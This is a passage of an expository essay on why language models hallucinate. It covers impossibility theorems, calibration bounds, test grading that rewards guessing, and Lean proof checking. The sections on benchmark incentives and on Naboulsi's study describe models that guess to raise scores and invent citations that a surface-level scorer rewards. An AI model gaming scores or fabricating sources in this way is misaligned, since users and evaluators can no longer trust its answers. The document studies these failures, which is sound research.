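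A sound system that must always finish will miss some sentences that have a proof or a refutation. A program can work through all possible proofs one by one and answer when it reaches a proof or a refutation of the sentence. It would eventually answer correctly for every sentence the axioms settle, but it would run forever on the others. To always finish, a system has to stop some searches early, and no computable rule for when to stop allows enough time for every sentence the axioms settle. Imamura adds that even a system allowed to run forever cannot cover some harder pairs of sets while remaining sound.

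### A program that consults the system about itself

Sometimes people can answer a question on which a sound system has to abstain. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, construct such questions. Their result concerns three properties, which they define more strictly than everyday usage does:

- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, although it may abstain. This is the same as being sound.
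- A group of people trusts a system if they assume that it is accurate. Their reason may be a proof, a series of tests or both, and they may be mistaken.
- A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system can have all three properties. The simplest version of the proof concerns a system, A, that judges whether programs always stop. It assumes that A always finishes and gives the same output for the same input. A program, G, runs A on the question of whether G always stops. If A answers yes, G loops forever. If A gives any other output, G stops at once.

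1. If A answers that G always stops, G loops forever, so A has made a false claim.
2. An accurate A therefore never gives that answer, which means that G does stop.
3. Since G stops, it would also be false to answer that G does not always stop. A has to abstain.

People who trust A can prove that G stops by following steps 1 and 2, which rely only on A being accurate. A cannot give that answer, even if it can carry out the same reasoning, because the answer would make G loop.

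The full proof also covers systems that behave randomly or sometimes fail to finish. Here G takes two inputs, a program P and a record of a run in which A judged P. G checks that the record is a possible run of A. If the record ends with the verdict that P always stops, G runs P on the same two inputs and puts "Not" before the result. Otherwise G returns 0. Suppose A had any chance of declaring that G always stops. Then a record of such a run would exist, and someone could give G its own text and that record. The output would have to equal the word "Not" followed by itself, which is impossible.

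Designers could train a new version of A that gives the right answer about G. But as Panigrahy and Sharan point out, the new version has its own G.

They also prove a version with a time limit, which shows that the problem does not arise only because programs can run forever. The question is now whether a program stops within T steps, which anyone can settle by running it for T steps. A program can run A on this question about itself, stop immediately if A answers "no", and loop forever otherwise. If A answers "no" in slightly fewer than T steps, the program stops in time and A is wrong. An accurate A that works that fast therefore has to abstain, even though people who trust it have a short proof that the answer is "no".

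Anyone, including A, can prove that if A is accurate, then G stops. To conclude from this that G stops, a person has to know that A is accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan let people assume this, as "trust" in A, whether the assumption comes from a proof or from tests. If it comes from tests, the conclusion is no more certain than the tests are, and it is not a proof in the ordinary sense. If people are wrong to trust A, G may loop forever while they are sure that it stops.

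The last extension concerns calibrated systems, which may express uncertainty. A system counts as calibrated here if, whenever it answers "stops" with probability p, the program's true chance of stopping is within 0.25 of p, and likewise for "does not stop". The troublesome program estimates p by running the system on the program's own text many times. It loops if p seems to be above one half and stops if p seems to be below. If the system answers "stops" 80% of the time, the program stops at most 1% of the time. If the system answers "stops" 30% of the time, the program stops at least 99% of the time. At exactly 50%, the comparison rarely ends, so the program rarely stops. The system can remain calibrated only if it never answers "stops", in which case the program stops at least 99% of the time.

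Panigrahy and Sharan require a near match on every question. This is much stricter than the weather forecaster's condition, since one freak day does not ruin a forecaster's overall record. Their theorem therefore does not prevent a system from being calibrated on average.

### The Consistent Reasoning Paradox

*On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as reasoning consistently if it answers a problem correctly however the problem is described, as people generally do with simple arithmetic.

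In one example, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two chemotherapy treatments, which deliver it at rates a₁ and a₂ per second. The problem is to find how long each treatment should last to keep the total time as short as possible. If the rates are 1/10 and 1/2, the best plan is to use only the second treatment, for two seconds. If the rates are equal, every way of dividing the dose takes the same time.

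A question can give a rate as an ordinary fraction or, following a definition of Turing's, as a program that produces approximations to it as close as anyone wants. Many different programs describe the same number. Bastounis and colleagues prove that if each problem comes with only one description, some specialised program answers all of them correctly. The paradox is that any system that always answers and accepts every description of the same problems will be wrong infinitely often, however much time and memory it has.

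In a simplified case, a₁ is 1/2 and the program for a₂ contains a copy of the system. While the copy works on this same question, the program gives 1/2 as its approximation to a₂. Once the copy has answered, the later approximations settle on a number slightly above or below 1/2, whichever makes the answer wrong. The question is again built from the system's own code, although Bastounis and colleagues stress that their problems are strictly easier than the halting problem.

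There is a proof that for every program that checks the system's answers, even one that makes random choices, there is at least one question where it has no better than even odds of telling whether the system was right. For some questions, a system can give the correct answer, but no system can give a valid proof of it.

They also prove that a system can avoid errors if it is able to give up. Given a question and a time limit, such a system outputs either "I know", with a correct answer and a proof, or "I don't know". In the chemotherapy example, it could compute increasingly accurate approximations of the two rates. If the rates differ, the approximations will eventually show it. If they are equal, the system can never rule out a difference too small to detect so far, so it always runs out of time.

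Bastounis and colleagues describe this behaviour with an "I don't know" function. Its value is 1 for each question the system will answer given enough time, and 0 for each question it will never answer. For these problems, no program can compute the function, and a system can only approximate it from below. Every question starts at 0 and changes permanently to 1 if the system finds an answer it can prove. The time limit is necessary because the system cannot work out in advance which questions it would answer with more time.

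The difficulty in the paradox comes from numbers described by arbitrary programs, and rewording a question is not enough to cause errors, despite what the paradox's name suggests. When the rates are ordinary fractions, a simple program can compare them exactly, however the question is worded. The errors that real models make on paraphrased questions must have other causes.

### How often would these errors occur?

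*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes hallucination as "pervasive rather than exceptional" because diagonalization shows that every model in a list fails on infinitely many inputs. But an infinite set of failures can be very rare in use. Suppose someone picks the number 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. Infinitely many numbers are above 20, but the chance of picking any of them is about one in a million.

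In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the negative result and strengthen it by constructing a single ground truth on which every computable model fails infinitely often. They nevertheless prove that, for any ground truth and any fixed distribution of questions, some training method makes the probability of a hallucination as small as desired, given enough correct training data. They conclude that when hallucination is a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not diagonalization.

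Their proof uses a "Rote Memorizer", which stores every question and answer in its training data and returns an empty string for anything else. It works because questions above a certain length are rare, so a large enough data set will contain nearly all the questions that anyone is likely to ask. The data set would be impractically large, since 26 letters and a space can form about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of just 20 characters. They also prove that data on this scale is necessary unless designers make further assumptions about language or about the truth. Their theorem therefore shows that infinitely many errors need not mean frequent errors, but it gives no estimate of how rare errors can be in a system that someone could build.

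The result also assumes that questions come from a fixed distribution. An attacker who has the system's code can write a question that the system fails on and ask it repeatedly, and a low average error rate does not protect against that.

Such questions are usually long because many of them contain the system's own code. Bastounis and colleagues calculate that, in MATLAB, their failure questions need be only about 3,300 characters longer than the system. Nobody will type such a question by accident for a model that fills hundreds of gigabytes. They reply that the question has to include only the code for basic arithmetic, which may be a tiny part of the system. They also argue that an AI on a par with people could not simply refuse long questions, since a person with a scrollbar can find the last digit of a string of any length. A person can do that, but could not work through a program of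 that length.

A short program could also call the system over the internet instead of containing a copy of it. Panigrahy and Sharan think such calls are not implausible once systems become general-purpose. Someone might well ask a coding assistant whether a script that calls the same assistant will ever finish. For their proof to apply, though, the script would also have to do the opposite of whatever the assistant predicts, and few useful scripts do that.

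Many domains fall outside these theorems. Imamura notes that two theories are decidable: Presburger arithmetic, which covers statements about whole numbers that involve addition but not multiplication, and the theory of elementary statements about the real numbers. Each has an algorithm that answers every question correctly, although it may be slow. Xu and colleagues cite a proof that the worst statements of length n in Presburger arithmetic take at least about 2 to the power 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some positive constant c. If c were 0.1, a statement of 100 symbols could need around 10³⁰⁸ steps. In such a domain, a system could in principle always be right, but one with a practical time limit would still have to decline some questions.

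The theorems are even less relevant to ordinary factual questions. The three chatbots expanded "PGGB" wrongly, although the question involved no paradox. The right expansion would fit in one line of a table, and a sound system that lacked it could have said so.

### The same limits apply to people

Suppose A is a person called Anna, who is always either right or silent. A program sends Anna a message asking whether it will stop, and then does the opposite of what she predicts, or stops if she says nothing within a day. Any prediction would be wrong, so Anna has to stay silent, and her friends, who trust her, can prove that the program will stop. By Panigrahy and Sharan's definition, Anna does not reason at human level, because other people can solve a problem that she can't.

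The definition requires a single reasoner to match every person on every problem, a standard that no trustworthy person could meet either. The theorem therefore shows a gap between a reasoner and those who trust it, whether each is a person or a machine. A second machine allowed to assume that A is accurate could prove that G stops, just as people can. Panigrahy and Sharan say that they do not aim to show that human reasoning is strictly superior.

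The older theorems also apply to people who follow fixed rules with pencil and paper. Such a person can compute only what a program could, so no method of this kind solves the halting problem. If a program could in principle reproduce everything a mathematician does, the theorems would cover all of the mathematician's output. Nobody has shown that human thought can do more than programs can, and people make mistakes whether or not it can.

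The philosopher John Lucas, in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose, in 1989, argued that Gödel's theorem separates minds from machines. For any consistent formal system of the right kind, there is a true sentence that the system cannot prove. Lucas and Penrose argued that people can see that this sentence is true, so human mathematical insight exceeds that of any machine. The usual objection is that people can see this only if they know that the system is consistent. If the system completely described their own reasoning, they would need to be certain that their own reasoning is consistent, and they can't be.

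Panigrahy and Sharan avoid this objection by stating the assumption. Lucas and Penrose needed people to recognise that any machine that might be their equal is sound. Panigrahy and Sharan show only what follows if people assume that a particular machine is sound. Their theorem allows a machine to match people on every problem if the machine is unsound, meaning that it sometimes makes false claims, or if nobody assumes that it is sound.

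### An impossibility theorem about confidence

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) proves an impossibility theorem without using undecidability. It treats a language model as an auction in which internal components, each with some of the relevant knowledge, compete to influence the answer. An ideal answer would report the components' knowledge truthfully, add no confidence beyond what they supplied, draw on every relevant component, and be the best answer that the available knowledge allows. The theorem shows that no method of combining the components can achieve all four properties when the components compete over a fact that they all hold.

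The title of Karpowicz's paper claims more than its theorem proves. Karpowicz states that the result is conditional and does not show that any answer is false. The theorem establishes an excess of confidence in the combined answer. In the version closest to real language models, the size of that excess depends on how the analyst divides the model into components, so a different division changes the figure without changing the model's output. It is hard to see how such a quantity could set a limit on true and false statements.

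Karpowicz's own example also supports this. A user asks about the outcome of talks between two countries, and the model has information that the talks concerned a trade agreement but not how they ended. The model could reply with exactly that. Karpowicz grants that this reply is truthful and uses the available knowledge. The drawback Karpowicz lists is that users may find it irritating or unsatisfying. A system that always replied this way would be sound.

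The more useful part of the work distinguishes whether an answer is supported by evidence from whether it is true. Karpowicz proves conditions under which a program can check whether an answer follows from a given body of evidence. An answer that passes may still be false, because the evidence may be wrong.

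## The statistical argument that training pushes models to guess

The best-known explanation of everyday mistakes, such as the invented meanings of "PGGB", is statistical. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a model fresh from pretraining will state falsehoods at a rate that depends on how many facts are rare in its training data. Kalai and colleagues generalised the proof in a second paper, which OpenAI released as a preprint in September 2025 and *Nature* published in revised form in April 2026. They also argued that developers who aim for high test scores tend to produce models that guess, because most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

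### Why a good predictor states falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" predicts well, because people write many sentences like this. But if a program writes such sentences itself, with plausible names, places and days, nearly all of them will be false. Pretraining trains a model to predict text, and the model then uses the same probabilities to generate it.

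Kalai and Vempala group together statements that a model generates with roughly the same probability, and call the model calibrated if each group makes up the same share of real text as of the model's output. This differs from a weather forecaster's calibration because it compares the model's probabilities with what people write rather than with how often its answers are right.

### From generating statements to classifying them

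Kalai and colleagues show that generating only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from false ones. They divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and imagine a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test items come from the same source as the training text, which they assume contains no errors. The other half are random picks from E. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as "valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in E. Their theorem is:

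err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model generates an error.
- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid items that the model classifies wrongly.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is usually small, because there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ measures miscalibration. Take the statements that the model rates above 1/|E|, and compare their share of the model's output with their share of the source text. δ is the difference.

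The proof deals separately with the two kinds of misclassification:

1. Some errors get a probability above 1/|E|, so the model wrongly accepts them. Each one makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability more than twice as large.
2. Some valid statements get a probability of 1/|E| or less, so the model wrongly rejects them. Their share of the source text is twice their share of the test. If δ is small, the model puts about that much of its own output at or below the cut-off too.
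3. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of this low-probability output, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors.

Suppose users ask about the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often, and the training text gave the dates for only 800 of them. Each question has 1 right answer and 364 wrong ones if we ignore leap years, and the theorem uses these two counts. The model always gives the right date for the 800 people. For the other 200, it assigns each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364. It therefore rejects the right date for all 200, which is 20% of the valid half of the test, or 10% of the whole. Here δ is zero. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 2 × 10% − 1/364, or 19.7%, and the true rate is 19.9%.

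Now suppose the model outputs "I don't know" for those 200 people. It makes no errors, and the theorem still holds because δ has risen to 20%. The model is no longer a calibrated imitation of the source text, because it gives a date only 80% of the time and the text always gives one.

Pretraining works against that kind of departure. It tries to minimise the model's loss, which is the average of −log(probability) over the training text. Imagine multiplying the probability of every statement above the cut-off by a common factor and rescaling so that the total is still 1. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the loss as this factor changes. If δ were not zero, a small adjustment would reduce the loss further, so training that has reached a minimum should leave δ close to zero. (This assumes that the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment.)

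The argument holds even if the training data contain no mistakes. A finite sample leaves gaps, and a calibrated model has to assign some probability to statements that might fill them. A model could avoid errors entirely by always saying "I don't know" or by reciting documents from the training set, but either would make it a poor predictor. A perfect copy of the source distribution would also avoid errors, but learning it would take far too much data. Real training data also contain falsehoods, which may raise the error rate further, according to the OpenAI preprint.

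### Facts that appear only once

The theorem is most useful for arbitrary facts, such as a person's birthday, which nobody can work out from other facts. The more of these facts are missing from the training data, the more often a calibrated model will be wrong, but it isn't obvious how to count facts that aren't in the data.

Alan Turing found a way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be something new, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate is the share of observations so far that are of things seen exactly once. Suppose a collection has 1,000 statements about birthdays. Ten celebrities account for 500 of them, 100 people have three each, and 200 people have one each. If you remove a statement at random, the chance that the remaining 999 don't mention the person it was about is 200 in 1,000. So the next statement has about a 20% chance of being about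 someone new.

Kalai and colleagues call the share of training examples that are the only answer to their question the singleton rate, s. For a person whose birthday never appeared, every date looks equally likely to be right, so the Is-It-Valid classifier can do no better on average than a coin toss. Doubling that 50% error rate gives 100%, and the overall bound is therefore close to the share of missing birthdays. With N training examples and at least K wrong answers to each question, their theorem is that, with a probability of at least 99%,

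err ≥ s − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If s is 20%, K is 364, N is 100 million and δ is zero, the error rate is at least 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or 18%. The last correction rises to about 12 percentage points with a million examples, and with 10,000 it is so large that the bound is useless.

They also describe a simple calibrated learner whose error rate would be at most about 20.1% in this example, so nobody can raise the bound by much. The learner memorises every answer it has seen. On other questions, it abstains as often as the source text does and otherwise picks an answer at random. It correctly gives every birthday that appeared only once. It errs only on people whose birthdays it never saw, and the singleton rate is only an estimate of how often those people come up.

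In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained very simple models, which choose each item based on the one before it, on facts about films and controlled how often the facts were repeated. As expected, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50% as the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%. Miscalibration also rose, which is why the hallucination rate could stay so far below the share of facts seen once.

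They then deliberately made some models miscalibrated by repeating part of the training data. In one small neural network, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucinations by about 40% without reducing accuracy. But in two other networks, late repetition increased hallucinations, and only early repetition reduced them, by 8–10%. The theorem allows a miscalibrated model to hallucinate less but doesn't guarantee it.

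### Errors that rare facts do not explain

Models rarely get national capitals wrong, which fits the theory, since every capital appears many times in the training data. The theory explains invented references to books and articles less well. These are among the best-known hallucinations, yet few publications should appear only once in the data, because authors, publishers and indexes all mention them. Kalai and Vempala say there is no statistical reason for pretraining to cause invented references. They say the same of arithmetic errors, since a model can learn the rule.

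Kalai and colleagues attribute some errors to poor models, meaning models that represent the material badly. For example, a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Language models also process text as tokens instead of letters, which can make letters hard to count. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3, which receives "DEEPSEEK" as D/EEP/SEE/K, answered that the word has two or three Ds, when it has one. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

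A model's design alone can force errors. A trigram model, an older type of language model, predicts each word from only the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model makes the same prediction for both, though one should continue with "her mind" and the other with "his mind". If the two beginnings are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much data it has. A model that uses more of the preceding text easily avoids this error, so better engineering can remove it, unlike errors about a birthday missing from the training data.

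### Why guessing pays in tests

Developers usually try to reduce hallucinations after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way the field grades models undermines these efforts. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. On a question about someone's birthday, a random date earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero.

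Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs L points and abstaining still scores zero. A model that has a probability q of being right can expect q − (1 − q)L points from answering. This is above zero only if

q > L/(1 + L)

With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% confident. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. A model that is 60% sure should therefore answer if the penalty is 1, for an expected gain of 0.2 points, but abstain if it is 3, because answering would have an expected loss of 0.6 points. One prompt in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) sets the penalty at 100 points, which raises the threshold to about 99%.

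Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) from four leaderboards in June 2025 to see how common right-or-wrong grading is. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (programming) and Humanity's Last Exam (questions from dozens of academic fields). The exception was WildBench, where another language model grades replies to real users from 1 to 10. Even there, an unhelpful "I don't know" might get 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing hallucinations might get 5 or 6.

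The survey is small, covering ten prominent benchmarks, and it includes only public tests. Kalai and colleagues say that developers in effect optimise for such scores throughout development, including when choosing data and algorithms. However, Kalai and colleagues do not measure how strongly the scores affect the finished models.

### Open rubrics

They propose keeping the existing benchmarks but including the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. For example, a right answer might earn 1 point, a wrong one lose 3 and "I don't know" earn 0. An equivalent rule gives 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Human exams have long used penalties for wrong answers, and researchers have often applied them to models, but usually without telling the model.

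A rerun of OpenAI's comparison between o4-mini and the more cautious GPT-5-mini shows how much instructions can affect the results. It again used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. With no scoring rule in the prompt, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, while o4-mini got 20.6% right. When the prompt said that only right answers earned credit, GPT-5-mini almost never declined to answer. It got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini, but its wrong answers rose to 76.7%. Its lower accuracy without the rule therefore came from declining more questions, not from being less able to answer them.

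In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. The method generates two answers and has the same model check whether they agree. If the answers agree, it returns the first one; otherwise, it abstains. The table shows average scores on SimpleQA without the method and then with it.

| Model | Rubric not stated, no penalty | Rubric stated, no penalty | Rubric stated, penalty of 1 |
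|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The method lowered every model's score on the ordinary test, so a developer who cared about the leaderboard would leave it out. However, it raised every score under an open rubric. Without the method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that always said "I don't know" would have outscored them.

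Abstaining was pointless when there was no penalty, so the researchers changed the method to choose the better of the two answers. The gains in the middle column come from this selection and not from caution. The method also helped when the researchers applied a penalty of 1 without telling the models, so caution raises scores mainly because of the penalty itself. Telling the models about the penalty has a separate benefit, because they can adjust. Without the method, Grok 4 scored 0.02 when it was not told about the penalty and 0.22 when it was.

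The experiment shows which choices a benchmark would reward, but not whether developers would respond to those rewards or whether models trained under open rubrics would hallucinate less.

Models also may not follow the stated rule. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites one study in which abstention hardly changed when the stated penalty did, and another in which models responded far more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors. A perfectly rational test-taker would respond the same way to an equivalent reward and penalty.

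The wording of a prompt can also affect how often a model abstains. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers told models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold. One prompt worked for several models, but Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%. A low score under an open rubric could therefore reflect a badly chosen prompt as well as overconfidence.

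Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model could learn to be careful in tests that mention penalties and still guess in ordinary conversation.

### Is hallucination "mathematically inevitable"?

Many reports of this work got its conclusion wrong. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* calls hallucinations "mathematically inevitable". Illinois Tech's library guide *Hallucinations are inherent to AI* also calls them inevitable and lists a news article headlined "OpenAI Admits AI Hallucinations Are Mathematically Inevitable".

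Kalai and Vempala warned in 2023 that their result does not mean hallucination is inevitable, although their paper's title suggests that it is. The OpenAI preprint limits the claim of inevitability to base models, which have had only pretraining. It describes a system that would never hallucinate because it uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. In a talk on the preprint, Vempala said that later training could in principle reduce hallucinations to zero.

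A model doesn't need to be large to identify questions it can't answer. OpenAI gives the example of a small model with no knowledge of Māori, which can simply decline a question in that language. A model with some knowledge of Māori has the harder task of estimating whether that knowledge is enough to answer.

Live Science also wrongly attributes the factor of 2 in the theorem to mistakes that build up as a model writes one word after another. The factor comes from the Is-It-Valid test, in which only half of the items are valid statements, and the proof does not use word-by-word generation.

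### Later training and search tools

The theorem holds for any model, but it gives a useful bound only if δ is small. Pretraining keeps δ small, but later training may not. OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions showed that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the answers they want. The theorem therefore sets no useful minimum error rate for a finished chatbot unless someone shows that δ has stayed small.

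Search tools also weaken the bound. The singleton theorem assumes that a model learns only from its N training examples, but a model that can look up an obituary may find a birthday missing from those examples. OpenAI replies that search is not a complete fix, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing. This is a fair point about incentives, but it doesn't restore the statistical bound.

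Search has not solved the problem in practice either. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) cites an earlier study that reported hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for commercial legal research tools, even though these tools search a database of cases before they answer.

### Do incentives cause the guessing?

The grading argument shows that guessing raises test scores, but experiments are needed to test whether those scores are why models guess. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) call their paper, *Incentives or Ontology?*, a "structural rebuttal" of OpenAI's thesis. Naboulsi tested whether incentives explain invented citations, using 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine and 12 versions of open models from different stages of training.

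Models invented citations at a rate of 4.8% before later training and 56.7% after it. Asking for sources raised the rate sharply in the later versions but not in the base models. Naboulsi also trained a simple scoring model that used only surface features of citations, without checking whether the cited works existed. It scored the later versions' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

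This increase is what we would expect if training rewarded answers that only look well sourced. But before the experiment, Naboulsi predicted that the increase would be greatest where the incentive to invent a source was strongest, and it wasn't. Another explanation is that later training teaches models to follow instructions, since a base model that ignores a request for sources has few chances to invent any. Naboulsi concludes that the incentive explanation is possible but unproven, because testing it properly would require changing the reward during training.

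Commercial incentives may also favour guessing. The Live Science article argues that users would abandon a chatbot that said "I don't know" to 30% of their questions, and that checking confidence takes too much computing for a mass-market product. The 30% is the article's own extrapolation, and its evidence about users is one anecdote from an air-quality project. The concern about computing is more concrete, because the method that Kalai and colleagues tested calls the model three times for each question instead of once. The article accepts that the extra computing would be worthwhile in medicine or finance.

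### Hallucination against breadth

Related theoretical work examines whether a model can avoid false statements without also leaving out many true ones. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024) and Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas (2025) study programs that learn an unknown language from examples, where a "language" is any set of valid strings and the program must produce valid strings it hasn't seen. The OpenAI preprint summarizes the results as showing that, for many collections of possible languages, a program that goes beyond its examples must either produce some invalid strings or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Researchers call the second failure "mode collapse".

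A puzzle with numbers shows how this can happen. A program receives examples from a hidden set. The set contains either every whole number, or every whole number up to some limit and only even numbers beyond it. No matter how many examples the program receives, the limit could be just above the largest of them. The program can avoid errors by producing only even numbers, but it may then leave out half the set. If it also produces large odd numbers, it may be wrong.

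In the puzzle, a cautious program misses some of the valid numbers it could have produced, much as a question-answering system that abstains gives up some right answers. These theorems concern whole collections of possible languages, so they cannot be used to work out how much breadth a particular chatbot would have to give up to avoid a given number of errors.

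## The counterargument from formal systems

The statistical limits on language models apply to a model that answers directly from its own predictions. A model can instead send its work to a second program that verifies every step, and the pair can withhold anything that fails. Such pairs already exist in mathematics, and between September and December 2026 they settled some of the field's best-known open problems. They are the best evidence that an artificial reasoner can be sound, meaning that every answer it gives is correct.

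### How a proof checker works

Most of these results rely on the proof checker Lean. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for proving computer code correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Mathematicians later adopted it and built Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that human experts check.

A Lean user writes a formal statement, which is a claim in a language precise enough for a computer, and then a proof of it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) stresses that the statement and the proof are different things. Lean will accept "2 = 3" as a properly written statement but will not accept any proof of it.

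Lean treats a proof as an object with a definite structure, much like a number or a list. The structure depends on the claim:

- A proof of "p and q" is a pair, made up of a proof of p and a proof of q.
- A proof of "if p, then q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q.
- A proof of "some number has property P" is a number together with a proof that this number has the property.

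The encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* gives a one-line proof that "p and q" implies "q and p". The proof is a function that takes a pair, a proof of p and a proof of q, and returns them in the opposite order.

The kernel is the small part of Lean that checks the finished object against a short list of fixed rules. One rule is that applying a proof of "if p, then q" to a proof of p gives a proof of q. The kernel accepts the object only if every piece follows the rules and the whole has the structure that the statement requires. Lean's website calls it a "minimal trusted kernel", and it is small enough that other programmers have rewritten it in different languages.

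Most of the rest of Lean helps people write proofs. Tactics are commands that build parts of a proof automatically, and some are complicated programs that may well contain bugs. But a tactic's output is a proof object, which the kernel checks like any other. Users can also type "sorry" where a proof should go, as overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* does in a practice theorem that 2 = 2. Lean lets them continue but marks the theorem as incomplete, and anyone who checks the theorem's dependencies will see the gap.

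### The sum of two even numbers

A number is even if it is twice some whole number. In Lean, the theorem that two even numbers have an even sum can look like this:

```
theorem sum_of_evens (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by rw [hk, hm, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first three lines are the statement, in which ∃ means "there is". The rest is the proof:

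1. The assumption that a is even is a pair, so we can take out the number k and the proof that a = 2k. We do the same for b, which gives a number m and a proof that b = 2m.
2. The theorem requires a number n, and we offer k + m.
3. We now have to prove that a + b = 2(k + m). Substituting for a and b turns this into 2k + 2m = 2(k + m), which is a case of the distributive law. Lean's library already has a proof of that law.

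The library's proof in turn relies on the definition of the whole numbers. Chalkdust's *Can computers prove theorems?* explains that this definition needs only two rules: zero is a number, and every number has a successor.

Now consider a beginner's mistake. "Both numbers are even, so a = 2k and b = 2k. The sum is 4k, which is twice 2k, so it is even." The conclusion is true and a hurried reader might let the argument pass, but it covers only the case where a and b are equal. To put this argument into Lean, the beginner has to offer 2k as n and then prove that 2k + 2m = 2(2k). If a is 2 and b is 4, that equation becomes 6 = 4. Suppose the beginner submits the distributive law as the proof anyway. The kernel compares the equation that the law proves with the one the theorem needs, finds that they differ, and rejects the proof. (In everyday use, Lean's tactics would usually report the problem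 before the kernel received anything.)

The kernel therefore catches a reasoning error even when the final answer is right.

### A fallible generator and a reliable checker

A language model that writes Lean proofs doesn't have to be trustworthy, and neither does a tactic, because the kernel accepts or rejects each proof. If the kernel rejects a proof, the model can use the error message to try again. Users receive only accepted proofs.

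Suppose that a model's attempts to prove a certain theorem are independent and succeed 1% of the time. Without a checker, the model is nearly useless, because about 99 of every 100 proofs are wrong and nobody knows which one is right. If a checker filters the proofs, 300 attempts give about a 95% chance that the user sees a correct one. If all 300 fail, the user gets no answer. The model's errors take time and may leave some theorems unproved, but none reaches the output. The relevant measure is therefore pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

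Real attempts are not independent, since a model may make the same mistake every time. This can greatly reduce the chance of success, but it doesn't make a wrong proof more likely to be accepted.

The design depends on a very reliable checker, especially if the generator is poor. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts 1% of the same model's bad proofs. Out of 10,000 attempts, it would accept the 100 correct proofs and 99 of the 9,900 bad ones, so about half of the accepted proofs would be wrong. A second language model is therefore a poor substitute for a kernel. Xu objected that screening models must also generalise to cases they have never seen. A kernel doesn't have to generalise, because it applies the same rules to every proof, however unfamiliar the subject.

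In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 AI mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. By mid-November the company had retracted three because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code, according to Xena. This is only weak evidence that papers with Lean code have fewer errors. If errors had nothing to do with Lean, all three would still have fallen among the papers without it about one time in six, and more often if the three shared a single mistake.

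### Machines that answer every question in a small domain

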